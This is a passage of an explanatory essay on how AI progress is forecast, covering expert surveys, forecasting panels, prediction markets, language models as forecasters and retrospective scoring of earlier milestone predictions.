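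Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a larger effect. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But the 50% date was 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks.

Several other differences between the questions could explain part of this 69-year gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had forecast the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. Only the task question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have predicted when employers would replace people, although the survey asked only about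 feasibility. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### What a reanalysis changed

Adamczewski (2024) reprocessed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, so some of the original fits were poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

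He also replaced the mean with the median and combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. Together, these changes give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. With the original method, the task forecast reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, while the occupation forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843.

The year 2843 is an artifact of taking the mean. If a quarter of respondents think that full automation will almost certainly not happen for many centuries, the mean probability can't rise above about 75% in that time, even if everyone else is certain that it will happen. The median passes 80% as soon as half of the respondents do. Taking the mean of the years instead of the probabilities would be far worse. When respondents were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer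 was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence in merging the two questions. He merges them because readers otherwise choose the result they like. Of seven articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the one for tasks and one gave both. This is a small sample, but Grace and colleagues had published the two dates together, and that evidently didn't stop people from quoting only one. But the merged date of 2073 is a compromise between two wordings and hides how much the wording matters.

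He most strongly recommends showing how much the experts disagree. The middle half of their probabilities for full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the average in the original graphs shows only how precisely the survey measured that average, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement.

### Panels with rewards for accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, recruits smaller groups and asks much more of each participant. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast catastrophes and technological milestones, some as far ahead as 2100. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed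 teams. In the last stage, they could read another team's arguments and revise their forecasts again.

The institute could reward accuracy on questions with early deadlines, but for questions reaching as far as 2100, participants would have to wait too long for a reward. For distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the best strategy is to do the same. But a participant with an unusual insight gains nothing from it unless the others share it, so participants also gave their own beliefs separately.

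The tournament also offered prizes for good explanations. A persuasive explanation can still be wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on designing such tournaments, sets the goal of rewarding explanations that are both persuasive and "predictively powerful".

Some XPT questions relied on one person's verdict. To avoid an argument over the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), one asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

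The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and sends out five or six questions roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy completed at least one of the first three surveys. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts get $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters get $1,000, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The AI Impacts surveys did not reward accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

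For a yes-or-no event, LEAP panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The published forecast is normally the median of the experts' middle values. For example, the experts' median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030.

Murphy and colleagues also fit a curve to each expert's answers and average the curves. On the work-hours question, the middle half of this pooled curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. They then divide its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

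total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts.

Here 53% of the total came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 47% from disagreement between experts. Across all such questions the split was almost even. A pooled curve describes the range of opinion well, but it isn't necessarily the best forecast, because averaging several well-calibrated curves usually gives one that is too wide.

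People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, which made no substantial difference to the results. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for instance if the lab employees who joined were more sceptical than colleagues who declined.

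### A vote share reported as a probability

In one LEAP question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" what had happened. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror that scenario, and the institute shortened it to a 23% chance of rapid progress in its online announcement.

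The shorter version left out the words "best matching". A scenario can match what happens better than the other two and still be inaccurate, so it is more likely to be the best match than to come true. One of the report's authors accepted this criticism and promised a correction.

The other problem, which took longer to resolve, was that a panelist's answer did not show how sure they were of it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) compares the question to an election forecast. A candidate who is likely to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but not a 55% chance. Similarly, a panelist who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and one who is only 51% sure could both answer 30%.

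A worked example with percentages from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expected share of the vote is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

The institute scores answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer is 36%. If it scored them by plain distance from the result, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two vote shares. Both answers differ from the 23% chance the expert gives to rapid progress.

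By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the average expert's prediction that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that it had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect them much. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands.

But the correction can't make this result fully reliable, because some panelists probably answered the wrong question. One superforecaster admitted doing so, and the researchers had confused the versions themselves. Another 23% in the report measures something different, the share of experts whose middle forecast had AI solving at least 90% of the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030.

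The institute had a good reason for the odd format. Nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but the institute can count votes in 2030 and pay whoever predicted them best. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the vote. The survey would be slightly longer but would show what the experts believe and still let the institute reward accuracy.

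The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included considerable progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, which could have influenced the answers. The institute's author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Nobody has tested how different scenarios would have changed the answers. *A major flaw* mentions a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The institute's author replied that very small probabilities are a special measurement problem. That seems right, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The effect on a forecast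 near 25% should be much smaller.

### Platforms and markets

People on Metaculus can change their forecasts at any time, unlike survey respondents, who answer once. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. With the forecasts numbered from oldest to newest, the nth gets a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median. On a date question, Metaculus averages the forecasters' cumulative probability curves with the same weights, and the published median is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

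With 23 forecasters, as on the question about AI-written papers in the top 50 journals, the newest five forecasts have half the total weight. With 118, as on the question about AI authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the newest 13 or so have half. This lets the community forecast react to news even if most forecasters never update their predictions. But a few active users can also move it a lot, and the number of forecasters shown on the page overstates how many people have much influence on it.

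Forecasters earn no money on most Metaculus questions, but they compete for scores and rankings. Metaculus awards medals for accuracy over different periods, and long-running questions count towards the medals for longer periods. Rankings can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Meteorologists developed proper scoring rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters (Witkowski, 2021), but these two aims can conflict. Suppose a contest has one question and a prize for the best score, and twenty forecasters all say 63%. Another forecaster who says 63% can only share the prize, while one who says 99% wins it outright if the event happens. Combining many questions in one ranking weakens this incentive, because forecasters who repeatedly exaggerate eventually lose too many points.

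A prediction market combines traders' predictions into a price. On Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if the event happens. Somebody who believes the chance is 63% expects to profit by buying at 40 cents, and such purchases push the price up until nobody else wants to buy. Traders influence the price in proportion to the money they risk, so one confident person with a large account can outweigh dozens of cautious ones.

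Manifold uses an automatic market maker, a formula that always offers a price, so a trader doesn't have to wait for somebody with the opposite view. In the simplest version, the market starts with a pool of 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, which gives a price of 50%. If a trader spends 50 units of play money on Yes, the formula adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool and then gives the trader Yes shares until the product of the two numbers is back at 10,000. The pool then has 150 No shares and about 67 Yes shares, and the new price is

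150 / (150 + 67) ≈ 69%.

In a pool of 1,000 shares of each kind, the same trade would move the price only to 52%. A single small purchase in a thin market can therefore look like a major change of opinion. Other traders who notice can profit by correcting the price.

On an exchange without a market maker, thin trading makes it hard to infer a probability from prices. The best offer to buy might be 30 cents and the best offer to sell 45, so any probability between 30% and 45% is consistent with the market. The last trade may also be weeks old.

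Market prices can overstate small probabilities when the deadline is far away. A trader who is sure that an event won't happen can buy No for 95 cents and collect $1 at the deadline. If the deadline is two years away, the profit is about 2.6% a year, which might be less than a savings account pays. Unless the exchange pays interest, few people will bother, and the price of Yes can stay at 5 cents, implying a 5% chance, even if nearly everyone thinks the true chance is 1%.

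### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate how likely one event is if another happens first. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress, measured as growth in "effective compute", would speed up at least threefold before 2029. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. The speedup would count if effective compute grew at least as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

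The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast it again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Their disagreement therefore seems to have been more about whether AI would reach that level than about what would follow if it did.

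Conditional forecasts have to fit with the unconditional one. If A is the acceleration and C is the condition, then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A given C) + P(not C) × P(A given not C).

A superforecaster who gives A an 8% chance overall and an 18% chance if C happens can't consistently give C more than a 44% chance, since 0.44 × 0.18 is already about 0.08. By the same formula, the overall and conditional forecasts are nearly the same when P(C) is close to 1. This is why the forecasters changed their estimates little when asked to assume superhuman scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long AI research tasks. Many of them already expected such scores by 2027.

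The two groups still disagreed widely about how a speed-up would affect society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for all four, while the experts' was above 18%. A large difference remained even assuming a threefold acceleration. Their written reasons suggest that they pictured different conditions. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this.

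In groups of eight and ten, one or two people can noticeably shift a median. METR warns that some averages are fragile because individual forecasts differ by several orders of magnitude. It chose experts with experience forecasting AI, so they aren't representative of AI researchers.

This method would suit the questions about AI authors. A platform could ask for the probability that an AI is listed as an author at NeurIPS if the conference drops its ban, and separately for the probability that it drops the ban. Readers could then see whether a forecast of 63% reflected optimism about AI or about the rules. If NeurIPS kept its ban, however, nobody could score the first forecast.

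### Language models as forecasters

Language models can now produce forecasts too, and some systems combine the forecasts of several models, much as a panel combines those of several people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. Some questions come from automatically updated data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the others come from forecasting platforms and markets, including Metaculus and Manifold.

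In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and sets the final probability. On the questions from platforms and markets, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median.

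"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin 41% of the time by chance. For Google DeepMind's entry, the figure is 14%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the benchmark can't yet detect.

The human forecasts are the larger source of uncertainty. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems have been answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

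Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to such comparisons earlier in the year. According to its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but many doubted that this would mean much. They cited the old human baseline and the many questions about data, where a machine can look up far more than a person can. One respondent noted that with enough attempts, some system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance. The company adds that the benchmark leaves out much of what superforecasters do, such as working in teams and updating their forecasts.

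Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, and the July results have made part of it out of date. When it wrote, superforecasters still had a clear lead on the platform and market questions, which demand more judgement. Its objection to the 2024 baseline is still sound. The market questions have a further problem, because a system that can search the web may find human forecasts for the same event. Its accuracy would then come partly from the forecasters it is being compared with.

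A test of scientific advances gave much poorer results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called CUSP from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models on events after each model's training data ended. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time and no model exceeded 53%, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 did much better at choosing which of four technical approaches would lead to an advance, answering 79% correctly.

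The way Wu and colleagues wrote the yes-or-no questions may explain some of the failure. They altered real results to create claims whose correct answer was No. In one pair about opioid drugs, the true claim was that compounds with a certain property strengthen pain relief without worsening side effects, and the altered claim was that they don't strengthen pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. Answering correctly required predicting the details of one experiment, which is much harder than predicting whether a field will reach a well-known milestone.

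All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a systematic bias towards caution. But part of the bias probably comes from the sample, because every date question is about an advance that had happened by March 2026, and scoring only such advances makes forecasts look too late.

Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 events in AI research, giving both the same background information. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and were also better at predicting dates. Many of the events had already happened when people made their predictions. They were told to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, with training data ending in October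 2023, and it was tested alone, whereas Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models.

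## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and a separate group ran a similar survey in 2019. Only the 2016 forecasts are old enough for a proper test. In 2023, Levermore compared them with what had happened and found that respondents had been about right on how many milestones AI would reach by then. The forecasts look much worse for research itself, because by late 2026 AI systems had done, or arguably done, several research tasks that respondents had expected to be decades away.

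### Five surveys in eight years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first survey, which went in 2016 to everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 survey, which went to authors at the same two conferences. AI Impacts invited authors at those conferences again in 2022 and expanded to six venues in 2023. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Almost all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

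| Survey | Authors invited | Answers | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML | 524, of which 296 usable | 2060, on an easier definition |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 usable | 2042 |

Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, rather than machines that beat people at every task. This standard is easier to meet, so the predicted date should have been earlier, but it was barely earlier.

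The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents.

The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 20% in 2019, 15% in 2023 (according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*) and 10% in 2024. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues compared about 400 respondents with about 400 non-respondents. On average, the non-respondents had 65% more citations and had spent two and a half years longer in the field. These differences probably didn't change the forecast dates much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of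 the 2023 results, would still have liked the organisers to weight the answers, but expected this to have only small effects.

Staff at the leading AI companies are a bigger gap in the sample. Portfolio reports that the survey's own organisers warned that the 2024 sample probably has too few of them, because their companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers see new systems first, so the published dates may be later than those the field's best-informed members would give.

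### Dates that keep moving earlier

The median dates forecast for high-level machine intelligence, 2042 and 2061, are still in the future, so they can't be scored yet. The combined forecast from 2016 also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within nine years, by 2025. It didn't, so that part of the forecast has a squared error of 0.01. A sceptic who gave a probability of 10% or less would have done at least as well.

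The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047 and 2042, a shift of 19 years in under nine years. Every revision made the date earlier, but well-judged revisions should go in both directions, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. A year in which the event doesn't happen should also push the median slightly later. If the latest respondents are right, the first ones put the date far too late.

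The later respondents could be the ones who are wrong. The 2023 survey took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, when researchers may have overreacted to a striking product. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do every occupation have moved less consistently. The predicted date rose from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

Different people also answered each time. To address this, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. The group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that individual researchers had become more optimistic by 2019.

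Forecasts for single tasks did move earlier between 2016 and 2019. In 2019, respondents gave an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. The 2016 forecast for the same task was 2049 according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, and 2059 according to Zhang and colleagues, who reanalyzed the 2016 data with their own method of combining answers. That method presumably explains the ten-year difference. The forecast moved earlier by 15 or 25 years, depending on which 2016 figure is used.

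Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues report that of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. It is hard to see why respondents would bring the date for every task forward so much when they had barely changed their predictions for individual tasks.

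### The tasks closest to research

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. Respondents put six of the tasks more than ten years away: wiring a new house, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and four research tasks, two in machine learning and two in mathematics. So AI researchers expected research in their own field and in mathematics to be among the last of these tasks that AI would learn to do.

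The table gives the wording where the surveys' authors published it.

| Task | 50% date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | Disputed |
| Solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023) | Disputed |
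| "Research and write" a "high-quality ML paper" | 2042 (2023) | Disputed |
| "Replicate" a "high-quality ML paper" | 2035 (2023) | Disputed |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model without help | By 2028 (2023) | Very probably met |
| The job of AI researcher: machines do it "better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2096 to 2140, depending on the respondents' region (2016) | Not met |

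The full wording of the 2016 question about publishable theorems required the AI system to think up the theorems as well as prove them. Only 31 people answered it, and their combined forecast was that this would take 43 years. In 2023 the forecast was 22 years, which made the expected date about 14 years earlier.

Whether AI can do this now depends on the words "routinely" and "autonomously". In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs, which makes "routinely" plausible. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that a top journal would publish it, and journals have not had time to decide. In April 2026, traders on Besiroglu's market, which has a similar standard, gave AI a 63% chance of meeting it by March 2030. Even if AI takes until then, the 2023 forecast will have been 15 years too late and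 the 2016 forecast 29 years too late.

**Long-standing problems.** Paul Erdős posed problems that had gone unsolved for decades and fit the general description, and Bloom estimates that AI has solved three to five of the harder ones. None is as famous as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a million-dollar prize for each. If the example sets the standard, AI has met this milestone only if mathematicians accept its solution to one of those seven.

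Experts remained divided on that stricter version in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Even many of the cautious experts probably expected it sooner than the 2023 survey's respondents, whose combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2050.

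ACL accepted a paper by Intology's AI system, Zochi, in 2025, less than two years after survey respondents had predicted that AI was 19 years away from writing a machine learning paper. People answered the reviewers, but the survey's wording covers only research and writing, so a reader who believes Intology's account of Zochi's role could reasonably consider the milestone met.

In a more demanding trial, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers review the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. These two rejections are evidence that current agents don't dependably write good papers, but they don't show that no lab could build a system that succeeds, especially when such conferences reject about three-quarters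 of human submissions. The survey question was only about feasibility, though, and the 2042 forecast for that already looks much too late.

**Replication and fine-tuning.** Repeating a published study should be easier than devising a new one, because the paper describes the method and the result to aim for. Agents that can do all the engineering for a new project can therefore probably replicate many published papers too. This evidence is indirect, and "high-quality" papers may rely on unusual amounts of computing or on details missing from the text. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, is a much smaller job and a routine part of many machine learning projects. The respondents' forecast for fine-tuning was at most a few years too late.

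In a 2016 survey, the median time until full automation of the AI researcher's job was 80 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe, 109 for those from Asia and 124 for those from North America. Respondents to the same survey expected machines to do every task better than people in 45 years. Those tasks include AI research, so the two forecasts can't both be right. *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi's commentary on the 2023 survey, described those results as "full of contradictions" too.

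Respondents may find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own work. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. This could reflect expertise rather than vanity, because people who know a job well see difficulties that outsiders miss. But their forecasts for the tasks closest to their own work now look like some of the worst in the survey.

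All of these surprises probably have one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they amount to much less than six independent failures.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 milestones

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Levermore worked out how likely respondents had thought each milestone was to happen by 2023 and judged whether it had happened. He first reported a Brier score of 0.19, then corrected it to 0.21. The forecasts implied that AI would reach about nine milestones by 2023, and he judged that it had reached ten.

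An expected total of nine milestones is a sum of probabilities, not a prediction that nine particular milestones will happen. Three milestones that each have a one-in-three chance together add one to the expected total, whichever of them happens. A forecaster can therefore get the total right while being wrong about nearly every milestone.

Levermore also tested whether different dates would have done better. The Brier score rose to 0.26 when he moved every date later by a factor of 1.5, so that eight years became twelve, and to 0.29 when he moved the dates earlier by the same factor. This is a good test for a general bias because earlier dates would have improved the score, not worsened it, if respondents had been far too cautious across the board.

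One can go a little further with the three scores. If the score follows a parabola when the shift is measured as a logarithm, its lowest point is at

1.5^0.115 ≈ 1.05,

or dates about 5% later than the ones respondents gave. Three rounded numbers can't support that much precision, but they do make a general error of 50% in either direction unlikely for the period up to 2023.

### What counts as chance

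Readers who commented on Levermore's work disagreed about what score chance would produce, and so about whether the researchers' 0.21 was good. Reasonable baselines include 0.33, the expected score from picking each probability at random between 0 and 1, and 0.25, the score from answering 50% every time. The researchers did better than both, but only slightly better than the 50% baseline.

A tougher comparison uses the overall frequency. Suppose a forecaster had known only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and had given each of them the same 28% chance. If ten did happen, or 31%, the formula for the expected Brier score gives

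(0.28 − 0.31)² + 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.22.

That is almost the same as the researchers' 0.21, assuming that Levermore scored all 32. Respondents therefore predicted well how many milestones AI would reach, but their views on which ones would come first added almost nothing. Predicting the overall pace of a field seven years ahead is an achievement, and respondents had to estimate the figure of nine themselves, so it would be unfair to say they failed to beat chance.

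The score also depends on the verdict for each milestone. Changing one verdict moves the score by |1 − 2p|/32, where p is the forecast for that milestone. The change is a negligible 0.006 for a forecast of 40%, but 0.025 for a forecast of 10%, so two changes of that larger size could move the score from 0.21 to 0.26 or 0.16.

People could disagree about whether AI has reached several of the milestones. One requires AI to handle telephone banking "without annoying customers more than humans", and another requires it to explain its moves in a game in a way that feels complete to a layman. Even a clearly described milestone can be hard to judge, because respondents were forecasting what would be feasible. A robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant might be feasible before any company builds one, in which case there would be no demonstration to confirm it.

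### What a test in 2023 could not catch

By early 2023, only six of the 32 milestones had reached their median date, and some of the others were still decades away from theirs. Forecasts for distant milestones were bound to score well at that point. If respondents gave an event a 10% chance of happening by 2023 and it hadn't happened, the squared error was 0.01, whether the event would happen in 2025 or 2100.

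In 2016, respondents expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 34 years, or around 2050. AI can very likely do this already, given GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, although Putnam graders mark written proofs and FrontierMath checks only final answers. If the 2016 forecast gave this milestone a 20% chance by 2026, its squared error would now be 0.64, up from almost zero in 2023.

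By October 2026, the median dates of 21 milestones had passed, so scoring the forecasts again would be much more informative than the first scoring was. It would probably show that some forecasts were too early and others too late. Respondents in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about the start of 2022, but respondents in late 2023 still put that in the future. Forecasts for language tasks were somewhat late. The 2016 forecast for when AI could write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks was 2026, about three years after chatbots could write a passable one.

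Errors can cancel out in an average over all the milestones if robotics milestones arrive later than predicted and mathematics milestones arrive earlier. Levermore's test with the factor of 1.5 moved every date together, so it could not have detected this pattern. The errors on mathematics and writing are the relevant ones for forecasts about scientific papers, and the researchers were too cautious in both areas.

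### Do AI researchers know when things will happen?

Grace and colleagues concede the main criticism of their survey, which is that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth" and treat them as one piece of evidence among several.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had discussed the same doubt in 2017. They cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and they accepted that scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict. They replied that progress over longer periods is often regular, as in computer hardware and solar energy, and that AI researchers could use such trends. They added that the average of many forecasts is usually much better than a typical individual forecast.

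The reply shows that good forecasts are possible, but the survey gave people little opportunity to make them. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and covered many subjects besides the milestones. The organisers paid respondents for completing the questionnaire, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. A third of respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, and probably few of them plotted a trend before answering.

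Averaging also can't remove an error that most people share. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. The combined forecast was 45 years. Both groups were trained researchers who had read much the same papers, yet at least one was badly wrong, for reasons that seem to have more to do with background than with knowledge of AI. The gap had narrowed by 2023, when respondents from Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

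Respondents don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far their view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that experts surveyed between 2022 and 2024 predicted that AI was still years away from simple tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. Many people would say that chatbots were already doing both.

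AI Impacts deliberately allowed for such answers. Grace and colleagues included all the 2016 tasks in the later surveys, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them. This keeps the surveys comparable and stops the organisers from imposing their own view of what counts as achieving a task.

The question format does not explain the late dates. Respondents had to say how many years a task would take, so they could not enter a date in the past, but anyone who thought a task was already done could answer zero years or give it a 100% chance. If more than half of them had done so, the combined forecast would have reached 50% almost at once. A date several years away means that at least half of the respondents were not convinced the task was done.

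Some respondents may have read the wording strictly. The essay also has to pass plagiarism detectors, and the factual questions are judged against an expert with internet access, an especially high standard in 2023, when chatbots often invented facts. This explanation is more convincing for the questions than for the essay. If it is correct, the forecasts for the easy tasks are easier to defend, but the forecasts about research are harder to use. Respondents who would not accept ChatGPT's essay would presumably not accept Zochi's paper either, so the 2042 forecast would be for something more demanding than the published wording suggests. If respondents hadn't noticed what chatbots could do, the criticism is fully justified.

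A small set of forecasts from 2026 suggests that researchers predict better when they know exactly what they are predicting. Before the trial with the unpublished NeurIPS questions, twelve of its coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, estimated the chance that the original researchers would rate a paper by the agents at least a weak accept. They knew how the agents worked but had not seen the questions. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. No paper was rated that highly, so the median forecast of 20–30% had a squared error of between 0.04 and 0.09.

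Seven of the twelve forecasters also expected any failure to come from a lack of creativity and judgement, and only one named execution. That fits the result, since the agents finished the engineering but still had their papers rejected. This is only one outcome, and the forecasters had designed the trial themselves. But they were predicting how a system they had studied would perform a few weeks later, while the 2023 survey respondents were guessing how many years it would take an unknown system to write a good paper.

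## How have superforecasters and domain experts done on AI questions?

Researchers who answer surveys about AI know the subject, but few have a record as forecasters. Most superforecasters have such a record but lack expertise in AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site dealt mainly with geopolitics, so it was unclear how well the superforecasters' skill would carry over to AI.

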